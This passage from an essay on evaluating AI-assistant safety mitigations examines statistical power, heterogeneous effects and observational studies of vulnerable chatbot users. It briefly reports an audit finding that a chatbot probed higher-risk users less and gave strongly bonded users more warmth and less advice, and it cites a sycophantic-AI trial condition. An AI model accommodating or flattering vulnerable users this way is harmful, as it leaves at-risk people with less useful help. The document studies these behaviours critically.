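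The experiment could have missed small effects. If the six groups were equal in size, each had about 149 people, and comparing one version with the control group would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.32 standard deviations. Pooling all five versions lowers the detectable effect only to 0.25. How well the conversations went would have been a misleading outcome. Many went well, but Foote and colleagues found afterward that people with a history of hostility were less likely to have a positive conversation, so the best exchanges may have been with people who were unlikely to offend again anyway.

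### Differing responses in the published trials

Four of these trials tested whether particular kinds of people responded differently. The next table shows what each trial reported, and the third column gives an estimate of the smallest difference in effect between two equal halves of its participants that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting. The estimates are calculated from the published rates, p-values and sample sizes. Adjusting for participants' starting scores would lower some of them.

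| Trial | Average effect | Detectable difference between halves | Reported differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaroszewski and colleagues, messages about crisis services | 9.1 points more use of services | 22 points | None by risk, history or type of crisis |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, sycophantic or neutral AI | 0.19 SD shift toward AI as a source of advice | 0.43 SD | None by social network, agreeableness or trust in AI |
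| Zhao and colleagues, two weeks without AI | 0.10 SD less loneliness | 0.25 SD | Larger with longer-held accounts, none by daily use |
| Angelucci and colleagues, access to Mindsurf | 0.29 SD better mental health | 0.25 SD | Larger with worse mental health at the start |

In the first three trials, the smallest detectable difference is more than twice the average effect. If half of users got all of a mitigation's benefit and the other half got none, the difference between them would be exactly twice the average effect, which is too small for these trials to detect reliably. The two trials that found no differences therefore provide little evidence about whether responses varied. An A/B test with a million users in each arm could detect a difference of about 0.008 standard deviations if the company surveyed all of them.

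The finding about account age is suggestive. Zhao and colleagues tested two patterns of use from before assignment, and the result (p = 0.021) would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for two tests. They suggest that people build an assistant into their routines over time. But early adopters differ from newer users in other ways, and the trial randomized abstinence, not account age.

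No published study appears to have fitted a model of weighted outcomes to find out whom an assistant's safety mitigation helps or harms. Companies seldom publish their A/B tests, so they may have done such analyses internally. Of the trials here, the Mindsurf study comes closest, though it estimated CATEs with other machine-learning methods. The estimates were positive for every woman in the treatment group, but each is an estimated average for women with similar traits, and the study tested access to an app, not a safety mitigation. Severe depression affected 7.5% of the treatment group and 10.0% of the control group. By Kallus's formula, the app could have caused severe depression in anywhere from none to 7.5% of the women, so the lower overall rate doesn't prove that it harmed nobody.

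Field experiments on live platforms have begun to group users in other ways. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) describes one that randomly gave a chatbot a relational or non-relational persona. It grouped users by whether their first session was for carrying out a task, socializing, exploring knowledge or nothing substantive. If that session happened under the assigned persona, the persona could have influenced which group a user was placed in. The researchers compared the share of users in each group between conditions and found no significant differences, with p-values from 0.20 to 0.95. That comparison would detect a change in group sizes, but it could miss an effect if the persona moved equal numbers of users into and out of each group.

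### Observational findings about vulnerable users

Much of the public concern about vulnerable users is based on studies without random assignment. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, and the association was stronger among those who used it intensely or disclosed more about themselves. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use it for companionship.

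The survey cannot show whether unhappy people turn to chatbots for company, chatbots make them unhappier, or both. The researchers also found no evidence that companionship use changed the link between a small social network and low well-being. The title of Stanford HAI's news article about the study, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), therefore suggests more than the paper establishes.

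Such associations can be unreliable guides to effects, as findings about heavy use show. On Character.AI, more intense use overall was associated with higher well-being. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, longer daily use was associated with more loneliness. In the deactivation trial, people who had used AI longer each day gained no more from stopping than others did. Only the Mindsurf researchers used random assignment to increase use, and the extra use made no measurable difference. These results don't contradict one another, because the products and participants varied, but no single account of heavy use fits them all.

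Assistants may also treat vulnerable people differently, which makes the associations even harder to interpret. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of companion chatbots, found that GPT-4.1 asked fewer probing questions of users at higher psychological risk. It also offered more warmth and less advice when users with a strong bond to the chatbot sought help. The researchers made 518 comparisons, and 12 effects remained significant after they controlled the false discovery rate at about 4%, so probably no more than one of the 12 is a chance finding. If vulnerable users do worse, the answers they get could be part of the reason. A randomized test of the cautious answers would avoid this confusion.

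Correlations can still suggest what to test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the finding about heavy users led OpenAI safety researchers to propose break reminders during very long sessions. Some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea stalled for months, until reports of severe effects on some users emerged. An A/B test of the reminders could have settled the question the study left open. OpenAI has since made the reminders more frequent for teenagers.
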